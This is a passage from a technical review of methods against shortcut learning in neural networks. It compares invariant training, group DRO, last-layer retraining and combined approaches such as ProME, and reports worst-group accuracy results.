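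If accuracy stays low, the cause may be too few examples or a representation that lacks the core feature. More data, or generated images as in CFKD, can make up for too few examples but not for a missing feature. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for MARLA. In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, for example, a new head was not enough. The core feature is most likely to be missing when the network had no pretraining and learned from a small or heavily biased dataset.

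Invariant training makes the most sense for a developer who has to train a network anyway and already has group labels or suitable environments for the training data. It is also the better option when others will build on the representation, provided that the method improves it. Group DRO hardly improved the representation in Izmailov and colleagues' tests.

If the shortcut predicts the correct label in every example, neither DFR nor group DRO can work, because some of the groups they balance are empty. The remaining options are to edit images, as CFKD does, or to have a person identify the unwanted features inside the network, as SHIFT does for text.

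Combining the families is worthwhile when the training method improves the features and a new head then makes better use of them. Chew and Wang found this with spectral decoupling, which keeps a dominant feature from suppressing others. ProME, by Wang and colleagues, also combines invariant training with a new head. For each training example, it computes the similarity between the example's representation and the average for its own class, then subtracts the highest similarity to any other class average. Exceptions to the shortcut tend to score low, so ProME splits the examples at the median score and treats the two halves as environments for IRM. It then refits the heads of the saved networks and chooses among them, as described earlier.

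ProME needs group labels only for the validation set. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. The earlier methods' figures come from their own papers, which used different training protocols, so those differences may explain part of the three-point gain. Delzer and Bender propose another combination, in which group DRO is used to fine-tune a network already corrected by P-ClArC or RR-ClArC. This would need no additional labels, but they have not tested it.
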